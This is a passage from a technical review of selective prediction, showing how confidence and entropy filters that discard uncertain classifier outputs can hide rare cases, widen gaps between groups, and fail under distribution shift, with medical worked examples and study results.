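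Both studies combined human and machine readings after the fact, which assumes that doctors read a discarded case just as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in the United States. The clinicians judged whether patients' acute respiratory failure came from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination of them. A model gave a separate prediction for each condition. The researchers picked out 28 predictions, from a total of 135, that were right only 10% of the time. One group of clinicians saw these predictions, while another saw the message "the model defers to you" in their place.

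On these 28 questions, clinicians were right 66% of the time before they saw any AI predictions, 56% when they saw the wrong predictions and 64% when the model deferred. The assumption nearly held for accuracy, but the clinicians made a different mix of mistakes. When the model deferred, they missed more of the conditions that were present (46%, compared with 39% without AI) and wrongly diagnosed fewer of those that were absent (21%, compared with 27%). Neither change in diagnosis was clearly distinguishable from chance, but missed treatments rose by 35%, a statistically significant increase.

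Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians read the missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though the instructions said otherwise. Deferral also made the cases seem slightly harder. The 64% does not estimate *h* for an uncertainty filter, because the researchers chose the hidden predictions mainly for being wrong, and a real filter also discards many correct ones. The study was also an online survey, so mistakes could not harm patients.

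The wording of the message matters too. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), people looked for animals in photographs from wildlife cameras, and their accuracy depended on whether they learned that the AI had deferred and whether they saw its prediction. A hospital should therefore measure *h* with the screen and message its doctors will use.

### Inconclusive results in medical tests

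Medical researchers met the same problem long before neural networks, because many tests can give a result that is neither positive nor negative. A scan may be too blurred to read, or a blood value may fall in a grey zone. *A systematic review of the clinical effectiveness of 64-slice or higher computed tomography angiography*, which covers scans for narrowed heart arteries, found that some studies counted such results as positive, some counted them as false positives, and some left them out. The review calls leaving them out the least preferred method, because these results are the most likely to be wrong and omitting them can make the test look better.

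Suppose 100 patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 72, negative for 8 and inconclusive for 20. Its *sensitivity*, the share of sick patients it detects, is 72/80 = 90% if the study leaves out the inconclusive results and 72% if it counts them as missed.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* recommends a table with three rows, for positive, inconclusive and negative results, and two columns, for patients with and without the disease. It also recommends an *intention-to-diagnose* analysis, which counts every inconclusive result as a missed case if the patient is ill and a false alarm if not. For the filter on the 1,000 scans, this gives an accuracy of 760/1,000, or 76%, the same as setting *h* to 0. The analysis is deliberately harsh, because a doctor who sees "inconclusive" can order another test, which they may not do after a wrong answer. But it prevents a filter from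 improving its reported accuracy by answering less often.

Studies still differ in how they count inconclusive results. *Diagnostic Performance of the MeMed BV Test*, a meta-analysis of a blood test that distinguishes bacterial from viral infections, leaves them out of its sensitivity and specificity because the studies it combines did so. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, which tested ChatGPT on 300 ovarian masses, counts inconclusive answers as errors in its main analysis and then repeats the calculation without them. Reporting both figures makes the comparison with the ADNEX model fairer, because ADNEX classified every mass.

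## When the filter removes the rare cases

A filter can raise accuracy while discarding most of the cases the classifier is supposed to find. The danger is greatest when one class is much rarer than the other, as in most screening, because the model's predictions tend to be less certain for the rare class.

Suppose one patient in ten is ill, so the odds of illness before a scan are 1 to 9. If a healthy patient's scan is 11 times as likely in a healthy person as in an ill one, the odds fall to 1 to 99, and a well-calibrated model gives a probability of illness of 0.01. If an ill patient's scan is equally strong evidence of illness, the odds rise only to 11 to 9, a probability of 0.55. Entropy is highest at a probability of 0.5, so it is 0.08 bits for the healthy patient and 0.99 bits for the ill one. To reach a probability of 0.99, the ill patient's scan would have to be 891 times as likely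 in an ill person as in a healthy one. Few scans are that clear, so an entropy filter discards ill patients first, even if every probability is right.

In experiments with one class made increasingly rare, Rabanser found that the filter accepted that class last as the cut-off loosened. But when the class was very rare, networks trained with added noise, which protects the privacy of people in the data, became wrongly confident about it. The filter then often accepted their wrong predictions before the correct ones.

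### A thousand patients, a hundred of them ill

Suppose a classifier screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom are ill. It correctly flags 60 of the ill patients and wrongly flags 30 healthy ones. An entropy cut-off then discards the 200 most uncertain predictions.

| | Ill, found | Ill, missed | Healthy, false alarm | Healthy, cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60 | 40 | 30 | 870 | 1,000 |
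| Discarded | 50 | 20 | 25 | 105 | 200 |
| Retained | 10 | 20 | 5 | 765 | 800 |

Accuracy rises from 93% to 96.9%, but sensitivity, the share of ill patients the classifier finds, falls from 60% to 33%. Only 30 ill patients remain after filtering, and the classifier misses 20 of them because it gave them a probability of illness near 0.

The score works in the usual sense, since 22.5% of the discarded predictions are wrong, compared with 7% of all predictions. But much of the gain in accuracy comes from the larger share of healthy patients in the retained group. Calling everyone healthy would be right for 90% of the full group and 96.3% of the retained group, so the classifier's lead over this useless rule shrinks from 3 percentage points to 0.6.

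If a radiologist reads all 200 discarded scans without error, the hospital finds 80 of the 100 ill patients. If the radiologist read 200 random scans instead, the hospital would find 68 on average, so the filter is a good way to choose scans for a second look. If nobody reads the discarded scans, the hospital finds 10 ill patients.

Pugnana and Ruggieri report a similar result for loans. In one of their datasets, 6.7% of borrowers ran into financial distress within two years. Accuracy rose from 94.2% when they kept about 99% of the predictions, ranked by highest class probability, to 98.0% when they kept about 75%. But AUROC fell from 0.861 to 0.738, and the share of distressed borrowers among those retained fell from 6.3% to 2.1%. Predicting "no distress" for everyone retained at the stricter cut-off would have been right 97.9% of the time. By these figures, that cut-off kept only about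 a quarter of the distressed borrowers.

The share of positives alone does not determine whether a stricter cut-off raises or lowers AUROC. On census data with 25% positives, the same tightening of the cut-off raised AUROC from 0.928 to 0.958, while on Taiwanese credit-card data with 22% positives it lowered AUROC from 0.772 to 0.695. The census classifier separated the two classes much better before the tightening, so it probably made confident predictions for more of the positives.

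### Deaths in intensive care

Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, studied the problem in intensive care, using the first 48 hours of a patient's data to predict death in hospital. The data covered 21,139 stays by 18,094 adults at a Boston hospital, with a mortality of 13.2%. They condensed 17 clinical measurements into 714 numbers per stay and set aside 3,236 stays for testing.

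They compared a single neural network and a single logistic regression with three methods that average several predictions: an ensemble of five networks, 100 dropout runs of one network, and five logistic regressions, each fitted to a different random resample of the training data. They used the entropy of the prediction as the uncertainty score. They also tried a *variational autoencoder*, a network that compresses a patient's data and then reconstructs it. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct the kinds of patient in its training data, so a large error suggests an unusual patient. Since it does not predict death, they used its error to filter the single network's predictions.

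Excluding more of the uncertain patients lowered AUROC with every method, and it also lowered the share of deaths among the retained patients. The filter had removed the patients with clearly higher risk, so nearly all who remained had a predicted risk close to 0. This narrow range of scores explains part of the drop in AUROC. The probabilities stayed well calibrated in every subset, so the model had not become worse at estimating risk.

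Meijerink and colleagues then retrained the models with *class weighting*, which makes mistakes on the rare class count for more. They weighted each death by the number of survivors per death in its training batch, which averaged about 6.6. In an ideal model, this multiplies the predicted odds of death by 6.6, so a patient with a true risk of 13% gets a probability of 0.5, and one with a true risk of 50% gets 0.87. Weighting therefore moves the discarded band from patients whose true risk is near 50% to those whose risk is near the average. A cut-off that discards weighted probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 removes patients whose true risk is between about 9% and 19%.

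With weighting, the most confident predictions included a fairly even mix of deaths and survivals, and AUROC rose as the filter discarded more predictions. Ensembles gained more than single models, but the difference was small when the filter excluded only 20% of patients, and Meijerink and colleagues doubt that anyone would exclude more in practice. Filtering by the autoencoder's error lowered AUROC slightly, probably because some of the sickest and most obvious cases are also unusual. Results on a dataset of bank customers were very similar, except that AUROC did not change much with the autoencoder.

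The weighted model was poorly calibrated, because weighting makes a model overstate the risk of death. Meijerink and colleagues corrected this with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve on held-out cases to turn the model's scores into probabilities. This reduced the calibration error to about 0.02. Engineers who do this should still compute entropy from the weighted probabilities and show doctors the recalibrated ones. Entropy computed after recalibration would again peak at a true risk of 50%, and the filter would go back to discarding predictions for the patients most likely to die.

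### Unfamiliar patients and corrupted data

Meijerink and colleagues also removed whole groups from the training data, such as emergency admissions or patients with epilepsy, and checked whether these patients got higher uncertainty scores than ordinary test patients. The autoencoder did better than chance for every group. The ensembles and dropout were close to chance for most groups, and they gave planned admissions lower uncertainty scores than ordinary patients, even when planned admissions had been excluded from training.

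This failure was less serious than it sounds, because only 3.4% of planned admissions ended in death and the model predicted their outcomes well without having trained on them. In general, the ensembles were more uncertain about the groups on which the model did badly, as they must be for the filter to remove errors.

The test with corrupted data went worse. The researchers multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10 or by 1,000, as a faulty sensor or a typing error might, and repeated this for 30 features. The autoencoder usually became more uncertain, but the ensembles on average became more certain. A model that has learned that fever raises the risk of death will predict an extremely high risk, with low entropy, for a patient whose temperature is recorded as 100 °C. Checking for impossible values before running the model would catch such a case.

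### Later studies

The 2020 study used small networks and one hospital's records. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested newer models on later records from the same hospital. The models used health records, chest X-rays or both to predict which of 25 conditions an intensive-care patient had, and the filter discarded predictions with high entropy. The table gives averages over the conditions. MedFuse is a network that combines the two kinds of data. AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when most of the patients ranked at the top have the condition.

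| Model | AUROC, no filter | AUROC, average over cut-offs | AUPRC, no filter | AUPRC, average over cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records only | 0.681 | 0.625 | 0.371 | 0.292 |
| X-rays only | 0.654 | 0.643 | 0.350 | 0.342 |
| MedFuse | 0.739 | 0.705 | 0.449 | 0.396 |
| MedFuse with class weighting | 0.742 | 0.764 | 0.447 | 0.532 |

Without weighting, the filter lowered every model's average scores, and two other networks that combine records and X-rays showed the same decline. These averages include extreme cut-offs that no hospital would use, where hardly any positives remain. AUPRC also depends on the share of positives, since a random ranking scores about that share. Some of its decline would therefore occur even if the model ranked the retained patients as well as before.

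Lechuga López and colleagues attribute this to severe miscalibration of the rare class. MedFuse had an average calibration error of only 2.1 percentage points over all patients, but 49 among patients with a condition and 9 among those without it. This split is misleading because it groups patients by whether they actually have the condition. For upper respiratory disease, MedFuse's error was 0.7 points overall, 92 among patients with the disease and 5.5 among the rest. A model that correctly gave every patient a 6% risk would have errors of 0, 94 and 6. The large figure mainly shows that patients with a rare condition get low probabilities, which also happens in a well-calibrated model. It is still a useful warning, because the filter did worst on the conditions with the largest figures.

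The paper describes the gains from weighting as small, different for each condition and rarely statistically significant, although the averages in the last row suggest that weighting solved much of the problem. Weighting also raised the overall calibration error from 2.1 to 4.9 points, as one would expect from the 2020 study.

*Knowing When to Defer* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) found a milder version of the effect in education. Three models predicted whether a pupil would answer the next mathematics question correctly, and were right about 72% of the time on 149,278 answers. Discarding the 20% of predictions that varied most between dropout runs raised accuracy by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points and F1 by 1.4 to 4.3 points.

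Wrong predictions had higher entropy than correct ones, as they should. But entropy was slightly higher when the pupil answered correctly than when the pupil answered incorrectly. Mitton and colleagues attribute this to class imbalance. The models could confidently predict failure on a hard question, but they predicted success on an easy one with only moderate confidence. An entropy filter would tend to keep the predictions of failure, which could harm a pupil if a school acts on them. Mitton and colleagues argue that the proper test of the entropy score is to compare it between right and wrong predictions. That is the right test for detecting errors, but seeing whose predictions the filter removes requires comparing entropy between pupils' correct and incorrect answers.

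Filtering can lower accuracy itself. *SECURE-AI* (Solkhan, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) filtered the output of a cough detector on recordings of which 22% were coughs. Keeping only the half with the lowest entropy cut accuracy from 78.2% to 60.4%, so the retained half contained about nine-tenths of all the errors. The errors were mostly confident false alarms, most of them caused by speech, so the rarity of coughs does not explain the drop. The detector also reported a cough only above a probability of 0.7, a threshold that an entropy filter does not take into account.

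### Remedies and their costs

Class weighting is the easiest remedy for a team that is still training its model. For a finished model, multiplying the predicted odds by a constant before computing entropy has much the same effect, provided the model is well calibrated. But Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Reject Meets Long-Tail Learning*, proved that weighted training followed by a single cut-off is not the best possible filter if the aim is a low *balanced error*. This is the average of the error rates in each class, counting only retained cases:

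balanced error = ½ × (share of retained ill patients missed + share of retained healthy patients with a false alarm)

In the example of 1,000 patients, filtering raises the balanced error from 21.7% to 33.7%, although it lowers the ordinary error rate from 7% to 3.1%. Fixed weights are not enough because the filter changes how much each error matters. Among all 1,000 patients, there are nine healthy patients for each ill one, so one missed illness adds as much to the balanced error as nine false alarms. Among the 800 retained patients, 770 are healthy and 30 are ill, so one missed illness counts the same as about 26 false alarms.

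With two classes, the best rule gives each class its own constant cut-off, but with more classes the cut-off depends on all of a case's probabilities. Narasimhan and colleagues built a method based on this rule that reweights a trained model's probabilities, and tested it on a version of ImageNet in which many classes had 20 training images or fewer. Their method gave a lower balanced error and a smaller gap between rare and common classes than a single cut-off on the highest probability.

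The cut-offs have to apply to the predicted class, because nobody knows the true class when the filter runs. In the example, the single cut-off discards 75 of the 90 "ill" predictions (83%) but only 125 of the 910 "healthy" ones (14%). A hospital can compare these two rates without labels, and a gap this wide is a reason to investigate. If the hospital then keeps every "ill" prediction and discards the 200 most uncertain "healthy" ones, the discarded predictions include 25 of the 40 missed patients.

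| | One entropy cut-off | Only "healthy" predictions discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Retained accuracy | 96.9% | 94.4% |
| Retained sensitivity | 33% | 80% |
| False alarms retained | 5 | 30 |
| Ill patients found if nobody reads the rest | 10 | 60 |
| Ill patients found if a perfect reader does | 80 | 85 |
| Total errors with a perfect reader | 25 | 45 |

The separate cut-offs find more of the sick patients in either case, and far more if nobody reads the discarded scans. But they also raise more false alarms and, if a perfect reader checks the discarded scans, lead to more errors in total. The choice therefore depends on how much worse a missed illness is than a false alarm. Pugnana and Ruggieri's cut-offs for AUROC involve a similar trade-off. On the loan data, they kept the share of distressed borrowers at 6.7% and raised AUROC to 0.904 at about 75% coverage, but accuracy stayed at about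 94%. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* describes another approach, which limits the share of positives and the share of negatives that the filter may discard.

Better reporting exposes the problem, though it does not change the filter. A study should give the sensitivity among retained cases and the share of positives retained. In the example these are 33% and 30%, and their product, 10%, is the share of all ill patients whom the classifier finds by itself. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compares methods partly by the classes of the cases they discard. Reliable estimates need large test sets, because with 10 of 30 retained ill patients found, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%.

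### When the output is a risk

All these remedies are meant for users who want a label. Many medical models supply a risk, which doctors use to sort patients into groups or decide whom to see first. On a ward where 13% of patients die, a predicted risk of 50% is nearly four times the average. If the model is well calibrated, half of such patients do die, and the doctor needs to know that. But an entropy filter treats a 50% risk as the least reliable prediction and withholds it.

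Meijerink and colleagues therefore distinguish classification from risk prediction. For classification, it makes sense to discard a patient whose outcome is uncertain for any reason. For risk prediction, the predicted risk already expresses uncertainty about the outcome, so the only reason to withhold it is that the number itself may be wrong. A rise in AUROC is then a poor test of the filter, since it may reflect only a wider spread of scores. The calibration error is more relevant, and it fell slightly when they excluded uncertain patients. But the differences were too small to support a conclusion, and errors in opposite directions can cancel out within the groups used to calculate the calibration error.

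For risk prediction they lean towards the autoencoder, which at least flags patients unlike those in the training data and does not treat a prediction as uncertain just because the predicted risk is near 50%. But it adds a second model that is hard to explain to doctors, and its benefit is difficult to measure from past records. They suggest a trial that relates its use to patients' outcomes and doctors' trust.

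## When the filter helps some groups and harms others

A filter can raise overall accuracy while lowering it for one group, such as patients of one sex or speakers of one language. The group may include both ill and healthy people, so checking only the rare class can miss the problem.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this on five datasets in which a misleading clue usually goes with the right answer. In CheXpert-device, a collection of chest X-rays, the task is to detect fluid around the lungs. Doctors often drain such fluid through a tube in the chest, so a network can learn to look for tubes and other devices instead. It then does worst on patients who have fluid but no device, including those who haven't been diagnosed or treated yet.

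| Dataset | Task | Misleading clue | Usual worst group | Its accuracy as more was discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair in photographs | Sex | Blond men | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird or landbird | Background | Waterbirds on land | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lungs | Medical device | Fluid, no device | Mixed |
| CivilComments | Toxic online comments | Mention of Christianity | Toxic comments that mention it | Mixed |
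| MultiNLI | How two sentences relate | Negation words | Neutral pairs with negation | Rose slowly |

In the first four datasets, the worst group made up less than 5% of the training examples. Jones and colleagues trained an ordinary network on each dataset and filtered its predictions by softmax confidence (the highest class probability). They then repeated the test, filtering by the variance between ten Monte Carlo dropout runs. Neither the training nor the filtering used any information about the groups.

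Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the filter discarded more predictions. On CelebA, however, accuracy fell in the worst group, blond men, where the network was more likely to be wrong the more confident it was. On MultiNLI, accuracy rose in every group, but the gap between the two worst groups widened. At half coverage, it had grown from 12 to 20 percentage points, with accuracy up from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next-worst. Dropout produced the same pattern with slightly worse results.

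### Why accuracy can fall

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the *margin* of a prediction, which is the model's confidence if the prediction is right and minus that confidence if it is wrong. (This is not the margin between the two highest class probabilities.) With two classes they measure confidence as

½ ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

where *p* is the highest class probability. Confidence is 0 when *p* is 0.5 and 1 when *p* is about 0.88. A silent failure therefore has a large negative margin.

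A filter that requires a confidence of at least τ discards every prediction with a margin between −τ and τ. If *F*(*x*) is the share of predictions with a margin of *x* or less, the accuracy of the remaining predictions is

*A*(τ) = (1 − *F*(τ)) / (*F*(−τ) + 1 − *F*(τ))

The numerator is the share of cases where the filter keeps a correct prediction, and *F*(−τ) is the share where it keeps a wrong one. Raising τ slightly removes some of each. Accuracy rises if this removes a larger fraction of the remaining wrong predictions than of the correct ones.

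The paper's main theorem applies to margins that are distributed symmetrically around their mean. It also requires the logarithm of *F* to be concave (never bending upwards) everywhere to the left of the mean. The normal distribution meets both conditions, and so does an equal mixture of two normal distributions with the same spread. Under these conditions, if accuracy before filtering is at least 50%, a stricter cut-off never lowers accuracy, and if it is below 50%, a stricter cut-off never raises accuracy.

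The reason is easiest to see with a bell curve. If its centre is above zero, the wrong predictions are in the tail farther from the centre, and this tail thins out faster as the cut-off rises. If its centre is below zero, the correct predictions are in the tail that thins out faster.

Skewing the curve towards correct predictions does not stop accuracy from rising as the cut-off discards more predictions. The theory does not cover a group with accuracy above 50% but a long tail of confident mistakes. The worst groups in Waterbirds and CheXpert-device were like this, and their accuracy rose and then fell.

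### An example with two groups

Suppose a classifier labels 10,000 cases, 9,000 from a large group and 1,000 from a small one. The margins in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, but the mean is 1 in the large group and −0.25 in the small one. The filter keeps only predictions with a confidence of at least 1.

| | Large group | Small group | All |
|---|---|---|---|
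| Cases | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Accuracy before filtering | 84% | 40% | 80% |
| Retained, correct | 4,500 | 106 | 4,606 |
| Retained, wrong | 205 | 227 | 432 |
| Retained accuracy | 96% | 32% | 91% |
| Share discarded | 48% | 67% | 50% |

The filter raises average accuracy from 80% to 91% but lowers the small group's accuracy from 40% to 32%, because it removes 74% of that group's correct predictions and only 62% of its wrong ones. The small group makes up a tenth of the cases but more than half of the silent failures.

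Someone who sees only the average might tighten the cut-off further. At a required confidence of 2, accuracy reaches 99% in the large group and drops to 23% in the small one.

### Comparison with a filter that ignores groups

The classifier was already worse for the small group before filtering. To find out how much the filter adds to the gap, Jones and colleagues compare it with a *group-agnostic reference*. This imaginary filter keeps the same number of correct predictions and the same number of wrong ones as the real filter, so its average accuracy is the same, but it picks them at random within each set. Nobody could use it in practice, because it requires knowing which predictions are right.

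In the example, the real filter retains 58% of all correct predictions and 21% of all wrong ones. The reference applies these two percentages to every group. If a group's accuracy before filtering is *a*, its accuracy under the reference is

0.58*a* / (0.58*a* + 0.21(1 − *a*))

For the small group, with *a* = 0.40, this gives about 65%, compared with 32% under the real filter. The large group would reach about 93.5%, so the reference still leaves the small group far behind. It also discards more of the small group (64%) than of the large one (48%), because more of the small group's predictions are wrong. Jones and colleagues call the reference the least one might hope for, but the real filters fell well short of it for the worst group on all five datasets.

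The shortfall can begin with the first predictions that the filter discards. These have margins close to zero, and about half of them are wrong in any group. For the worst group to match the reference, the filter has to discard at least as large a fraction of its errors as of the other groups' errors. If the worst group's error rate is 30% and the rate elsewhere is 10%, the share of its predictions with margins close to zero must be at least three times as large as in the other groups.

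Jones and colleagues proved that this condition is necessary when accuracy before filtering is above 50% in both the worst group and the rest. In simulations with normally distributed margins, groups rarely met it. They also proved that if the two groups' margins follow bell-shaped curves that differ only in position, the filter doesn't beat the reference at any cut-off. The margins in the example fit this description, and those on CheXpert-device roughly do.

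### How general the finding is

Jones and colleagues chose datasets on which earlier work had shown that networks rely on misleading clues. Their results therefore show that filtering can widen gaps between groups, but not how often it does.

*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) repeated the comparison with three ready-made models that classify a photograph by matching it to written descriptions. For Waterbirds, the descriptions used either the names of 200 bird species or just "waterbird" and "landbird". Predictions were filtered by the difference between the two highest class scores. At a target coverage of 80%, the worst group's error rate was clearly above the group-agnostic reference in five of the six combinations of model and description. In one of them it was 28.1%, compared with 22.7% for the reference.

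Their results also allow a rough check of the 50% rule. The table shows error rates among retained predictions at target coverages of 90% and 70%.

| Model and description | Worst group, 90% | Worst group, 70% | All, 90% | All, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP, species | 30.6% | 24.0% | 12.6% | 6.9% |
| LAION CLIP, species | 30.0% | 21.4% | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| SigLIP, species | 6.7% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
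| OpenAI CLIP, two names | 57.2% | 60.8% | 27.9% | 24.6% |
| LAION CLIP, two names | 73.0% | 78.6% | 37.2% | 34.7% |
| SigLIP, two names | 51.2% | 52.7% | 14.6% | 10.3% |

The overall error rate fell in every row. The worst group's error rate fell where it started below 50% and rose where it started above 50%, as the theorem predicts for symmetric margins, although the rise for SigLIP was small. A team with labelled data can therefore get an early warning by checking for groups in which the classifier is wrong more than half the time.

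Sahoo and colleagues also tested NICO++, a collection of photographs of 60 kinds of object in six contexts, and found that no context did clearly worse than the reference. The shortfall therefore depends on the data, and it may be small where the background isn't a misleading clue to the answer.

Filtering can widen the gap in error rates between groups of people. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) used data on people's education and work to predict whether they had a high income. An ordinary filter set to keep about 80% of predictions raised a random forest's accuracy from 78% to 83%. But among the predictions it kept, the share of high earners labelled as low earners fell for white men and rose for the other groups. The gap in this share between white men and Black women widened to 40 percentage points. The rare-class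 effect may explain part of this gap if high earners are less common among Black women in the data.

*FairlyUncertain* (2024), a benchmark for uncertainty in fair classification, found that discarding uncertain predictions lowered the overall error rate. But the gap between demographic groups in how often they received a favourable prediction sometimes shrank and sometimes grew, much as it did with random discarding. This gap does not measure accuracy, so the finding neither confirms nor contradicts the result of Jones and colleagues.

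### Unequal discard rates

Jones and colleagues studied accuracy and left the fairness of unequal discard rates to later work. These rates matter because a discarded case may wait longer for an answer or never get one. On Waterbirds with species names, Sahoo and colleagues found that coverage of the worst-served group was 13 to 22 percentage points below overall coverage.

A single cut-off can harm a group by letting through more errors or by discarding more predictions. *XDecideBench* (2026) set cut-offs on English data to keep the error rate at 5%, then applied them to other languages. In a task on how two sentences relate, the error rate rose to between 7.8% and 12.4% in German and French for the six models tested. In languages with little text on the web, one model's error rate averaged 22.4%. On MASSIVE, a collection of requests to a voice assistant, error rates mostly stayed near the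 target, but the models answered less often. One model answered 46.8% of the English requests and only 10.8% of the Swahili ones. Detecting both problems requires comparing error rates and discard rates across groups.

Discard rates do not always differ between groups. In the study of pupils' mathematics answers, Mitton and colleagues found that a filter meant to discard 20% of predictions discarded 19% to 22% for girls, boys and pupils of unspecified gender. It discarded more for older pupils (22% to 29%) than for younger ones (15% to 18%). Mitton and colleagues consider this fair because older pupils probably face harder questions. That is reasonable if a teacher can easily assess the pupils whose predictions are discarded, but a missing prediction is just as much of a loss to a pupil when the questions are harder.

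Comparing only broad groups can also hide a difference. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that filtering by confidence harms small subgroups most, while most fairness checks cover only broad ones. Separate comparisons of men with women and of white people with Black people could both miss part of the gap that Lenders and colleagues found for Black women. However, finer groups contain fewer cases. Sahoo and colleagues report a group's error rate only if the filter retains at least 25 of its images, and an estimate from 25 images is still rough.

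### Training for the worst group

Because large gaps before filtering make it hard to match the reference, Jones and colleagues tried to close them during training. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all examples, to which a group of 56 birds among 4,795 contributes very little. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, instead minimises

max over groups *g* of (average loss in group *g*)

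so at each stage the network works on whichever group it currently handles worst.

This made accuracy before filtering much more even across groups. The worst group's accuracy then rose consistently as the filter discarded more, at about the same rate as under the reference, although small shortfalls remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. Equal accuracy alone would not guarantee this improvement, but the training also made the groups' margins more similar. There were exceptions, such as two MultiNLI groups whose accuracy dropped at about 20% coverage. Jones and colleagues inspected the 20 most confident predictions in these groups and found that 17 of the examples were mislabeled, so the drop may be due more to the test data than to the method.

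Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, though not for new cases. A hospital may not have recorded the relevant attribute, or may not know which clue its network has learned. In *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation*, Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026) point out that Group DRO can also lower overall performance. They train a separate model for each patient group, along with a program that chooses between these models and a clinician for each case. They report better tradeoffs between accuracy, fairness and clinicians' workload, but their system also needs group labels for training.

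### Separate cut-offs and other remedies

Giving each group its own cut-off doesn't require retraining the model. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) found that this works well for conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible labels for each image. With one shared cut-off, an ordinary model's sets contained the true label for 89% of all images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. Separate cut-offs raised this rate, called coverage, by up to 34.5 percentage points for the worst group. The choice of training method changed the worst group's coverage by up to 35.8 points with a shared cut-off, but by no more than 2.4 points with separate ones.

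This success does not carry over to discarding, because a set can grow until it contains the true label, while a filter can only keep or discard the answers the model has already given. In the example with two groups, no cut-off raises the small group's accuracy above 40%. If the hospital required 91% accuracy in both groups, it would have to discard every prediction for the small group.

Where confidence does carry some information, separate cut-offs can equalise error rates but result in unequal coverage. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) gave each language in MASSIVE its own cut-off for a 5% error rate. English still kept 80% of its predictions, 14 percentage points more than the average language. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, reports a far larger gap on AfriMMLU, a set of exam questions translated into African languages. To keep their error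 rate as low as in English, language models could answer only 7.6% of these questions.

The cause was that confidence ranked answers poorly in the African languages. A correct answer had a 0.60 chance of having higher confidence than a wrong one in those languages, compared with 0.82 in English. Recalibrating each language improved the probabilities but kept the ranking, so the 7.6% did not change. When Grimbly kept only English questions hard enough to lower accuracy to that of the African languages, the difference in ranking almost disappeared. Low accuracy and uninformative confidence thus tend to occur together, which fits Jones and colleagues' emphasis on closing gaps before filtering.

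Changing the uncertainty score can make coverage more equal across groups without using group labels. Sahoo and colleagues replaced the difference between the two highest class scores with the highest score alone. On Waterbirds with species names, the coverage gap fell from 13–22 percentage points to 4–6, but the overall error rate rose by 1.5–2.3 points. On NICO++, the same change raised the worst context's error rate by 5.4–6.6 points.

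Adding random noise to a score also evens out coverage, because random discarding removes about the same share of each group. Sahoo and colleagues therefore test whether a new score does better than the old one with noise added. The new score did better on Waterbirds, but for one of the three models on NICO++, the old score with some amount of noise did at least as well on both coverage and error.

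The filter that Lenders and colleagues propose also discards predictions that look unfair. It first searches for groups to which the model gives unfavourable predictions unusually often. For a person in such a group, it finds the ten most similar white men and the ten most similar people from other groups, and compares the share of each set that has a high income. If the difference exceeds 30 percentage points, it treats a prediction of low income as unfair. It discards the prediction if the model was confident, and may reverse it if the model was not.

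On the income data, this halved the gap between the groups to 20 percentage points, with an accuracy of 80% instead of 83%. A reviewer also sees the reason for each such discard and can uphold the prediction if, for example, the similar white men all work longer hours. The method needs each person's sex and race when it makes the prediction, and some organisations do not collect that information.

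Unequal discard rates may also be unlawful. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a hypothetical British lender that withholds uncertain predictions from its loan officers. Applicants from groups with sparse credit histories would more often face a slower review that depends on the individual officer. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this disadvantage can count as discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, even though the cut-off is the same for everyone.

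They consider it legally safer to show every prediction and flag the uncertain ones, but they are unsure whether this leads to better decisions. Wrong predictions misled the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study, so a flag would help only if it made people properly sceptical of the prediction beside it.

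## When new data differ from the training data

A cut-off's expected error rate holds only for cases like those used to set it. If a hospital buys a new scanner, admits older patients or installs a classifier trained elsewhere, the new data differ from the old. Researchers call this *distribution shift*. In one kind, *covariate shift*, the inputs change but the possible labels stay the same. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) describes covariate shift as underexplored in selective classification.

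Suppose a second hospital uses the filter that discards 200 of 1,000 scans. A machine there smooths its images, which erases a faint sign of disease in 110 scans that the classifier would otherwise have labelled correctly. The classifier now labels these scans "healthy" with high confidence. Ten other correct predictions become slightly less certain, enough for the filter to discard them.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
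|---|---|---|
| Discarded, correct | 140 | 150 |
| Discarded, wrong | 60 | 60 |
| Retained, correct | 760 | 640 |
| Retained, wrong | 40 | 150 |
| Share discarded | 20% | 21% |
| Retained accuracy | 95% | 81% |

The number of silent failures nearly quadruples, but a discard rate of 21% is within normal variation, so it raises no alarm. A radiologist who reads the discarded scans won't notice the problem either, because those scans contain as many errors as before.

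### Why confidence can stay high

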